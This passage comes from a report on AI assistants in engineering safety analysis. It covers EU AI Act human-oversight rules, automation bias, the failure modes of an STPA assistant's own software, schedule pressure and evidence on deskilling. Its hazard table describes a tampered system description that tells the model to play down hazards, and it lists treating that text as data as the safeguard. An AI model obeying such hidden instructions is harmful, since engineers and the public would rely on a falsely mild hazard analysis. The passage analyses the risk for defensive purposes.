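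An AI built into the water heater to cut the power when the water gets too hot could therefore be a safety component. An assistant that helps an engineer write the hazard table is not part of the heater, so Article 14 probably does not apply to it. This is an inference from the definition, so a company should get legal advice on its own case, particularly if it sells the assistant as a way to prevent accidents.

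The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act where fewer of its duties apply. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this means machines are no longer subject to the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission is to add safety requirements for such AI to the machinery rules instead.

Even where Article 14 applies, being aware of automation bias is weak protection against it. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people saw several warnings that the AI could be wrong and still followed its mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Suppliers can display warnings, but they don't control how much time an employer gives the analyst.

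Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A company could adopt a similar rule for hazards, removing one from the list only after two people have each checked the design and agreed to reject it.

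### Analysing the assistant's own software

An assessor also needs to know how the software around the model could fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, applies STPA to such software. The controllers in its analysis are the model, the automatic checks on the model's output, the step that compares several models, the control on exporting reports, and the engineer.

| Hazard | Consequence for the assessor | Safeguard |
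|---|---|---|
| The tool does not log a request to the model | The origin of some entries is unknown | Log every request |
| Parts of one analysis come from different model versions without notice | Test results for one version may not apply to the rest | Record the exact version at each step |
| The model's standing instructions change between runs | Two analyses are not comparable | Record a fingerprint of the instructions |
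| The tool emails a report with unresolved errors | A draft looks like a finished analysis | Block the email until someone fixes the errors or writes a reason for sending it |
| A tampered system description tells the model to play down hazards | Entries are missing or too mild | Treat the description as data and report any instructions hidden in it |

The researchers' own results show why versions matter. Given the same three systems and settings, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer lists are not necessarily better, but a table that combines output from both models could cover one controller more thoroughly than another.

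When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight incomplete answers, the tool filled the corresponding table cells with "not applicable" and recorded the failure in its log. An assessor who sees only the table could mistake "not applicable" for a considered judgement. A label such as "no answer received" would be safer.

By default, the log stores a fingerprint of each request and reply, not the text. An assessor can use the fingerprint to confirm that a saved conversation is unaltered, but can't use it to recover what the analyst asked if nobody saved the conversation. A team that expects an assessment should therefore turn on the option to keep the full text and store it where confidential designs are safe.

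The researchers evaluated the method by having the tool analyse a description of itself, then searching the result for eight safeguards by keyword. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced three. The Claude pair also produced all eight for a different tool that reviews computer code. The researchers conclude that a capable model can derive the safeguards from a tool's design.

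That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the models' instructions already contained the eight safeguards and spelled out many of the matching hazards. Only the weaker pair was tested without those instructions. Over three runs, it mentioned an average of 4.7 safeguards without the instructions and 3.0 with them. This suggests that ordinary STPA brings up many of these problems, but not that the instructions help to find them.

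The keyword search also does not separate AI tools from other machines as cleanly as the researchers claim. The weaker pair scored zero on a car's brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system under the full instructions, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.7 out of 8 on the pump. Practising safety engineers did not score any of the analyses, which the researchers call the most important check still missing. The list of hazards is still useful because an assessor can test for each one directly, for instance by asking the team to produce the log entry for a randomly chosen cell.

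### Schedules that shrink

Some effects of an assistant, such as the pressure on schedules described earlier, appear only after several projects. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants add to this pressure by promising to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%.

Suppose an analyst has 40 hours and spends 12 of them on formatting and cross-references. Siddique expects an assistant to save about 30% of the time spent on such work, or 3.6 hours here. If the manager cuts the schedule to 24 hours, as in Siddique's example, the time left for thinking about hazards falls from 28 hours to 15.6. The assistant would have to replace more than 12 hours of the analyst's search for hazards, and writing a draft quickly doesn't show that it can.

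Siddique has no data on how often companies do this, but his advice does not depend on how common it is. He recommends setting a minimum time for the analysis and treating any reduction as a safety decision in its own right. An assessor can ask who approved the hours and whether they match the conditions of the trial that justified the workflow.

The team can also record when the analyst found each hazard. If she was still finding new ones in the last hour of her independent search, she probably stopped too early, regardless of how much time was scheduled.

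### Losing skill, or never gaining it

The procedures in this report rely on analysts who can find hazards without help, and regular use of an assistant might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out adenomas. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

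| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, even established skills can weaken within months.

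But the study was observational, and other things changed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out in a comment for the Science Media Centre that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed as well. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it does not establish how much skill AI takes away.

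Engineering has better evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the unassisted group 67%. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the programming tasks. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves.

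The experiment covered a single short session and measured skills that people failed to gain rather than skills they lost. No comparable study appears to exist for safety analysts, but the concern is at least as plausible for them. Siddique argues that engineers build experience and judgement by predicting how a system will fail and later seeing what happens, and a junior analyst who only edits an assistant's predictions makes few of her own. If she writes the first list herself, she gets that practice and can then ask the assistant to explain the entries she missed.

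Siddique also conjectures that experienced users will first learn to compensate for an assistant's influence and then become complacent. A company can watch for this by having each analyst examine a small system with planted hazards, without the assistant, once or twice a year. One small test is weak evidence about one analyst, so the company should look at the whole team's results over several rounds and compare them with a round held before the company introduced the assistant. A company that has not yet introduced one should run that first round now.
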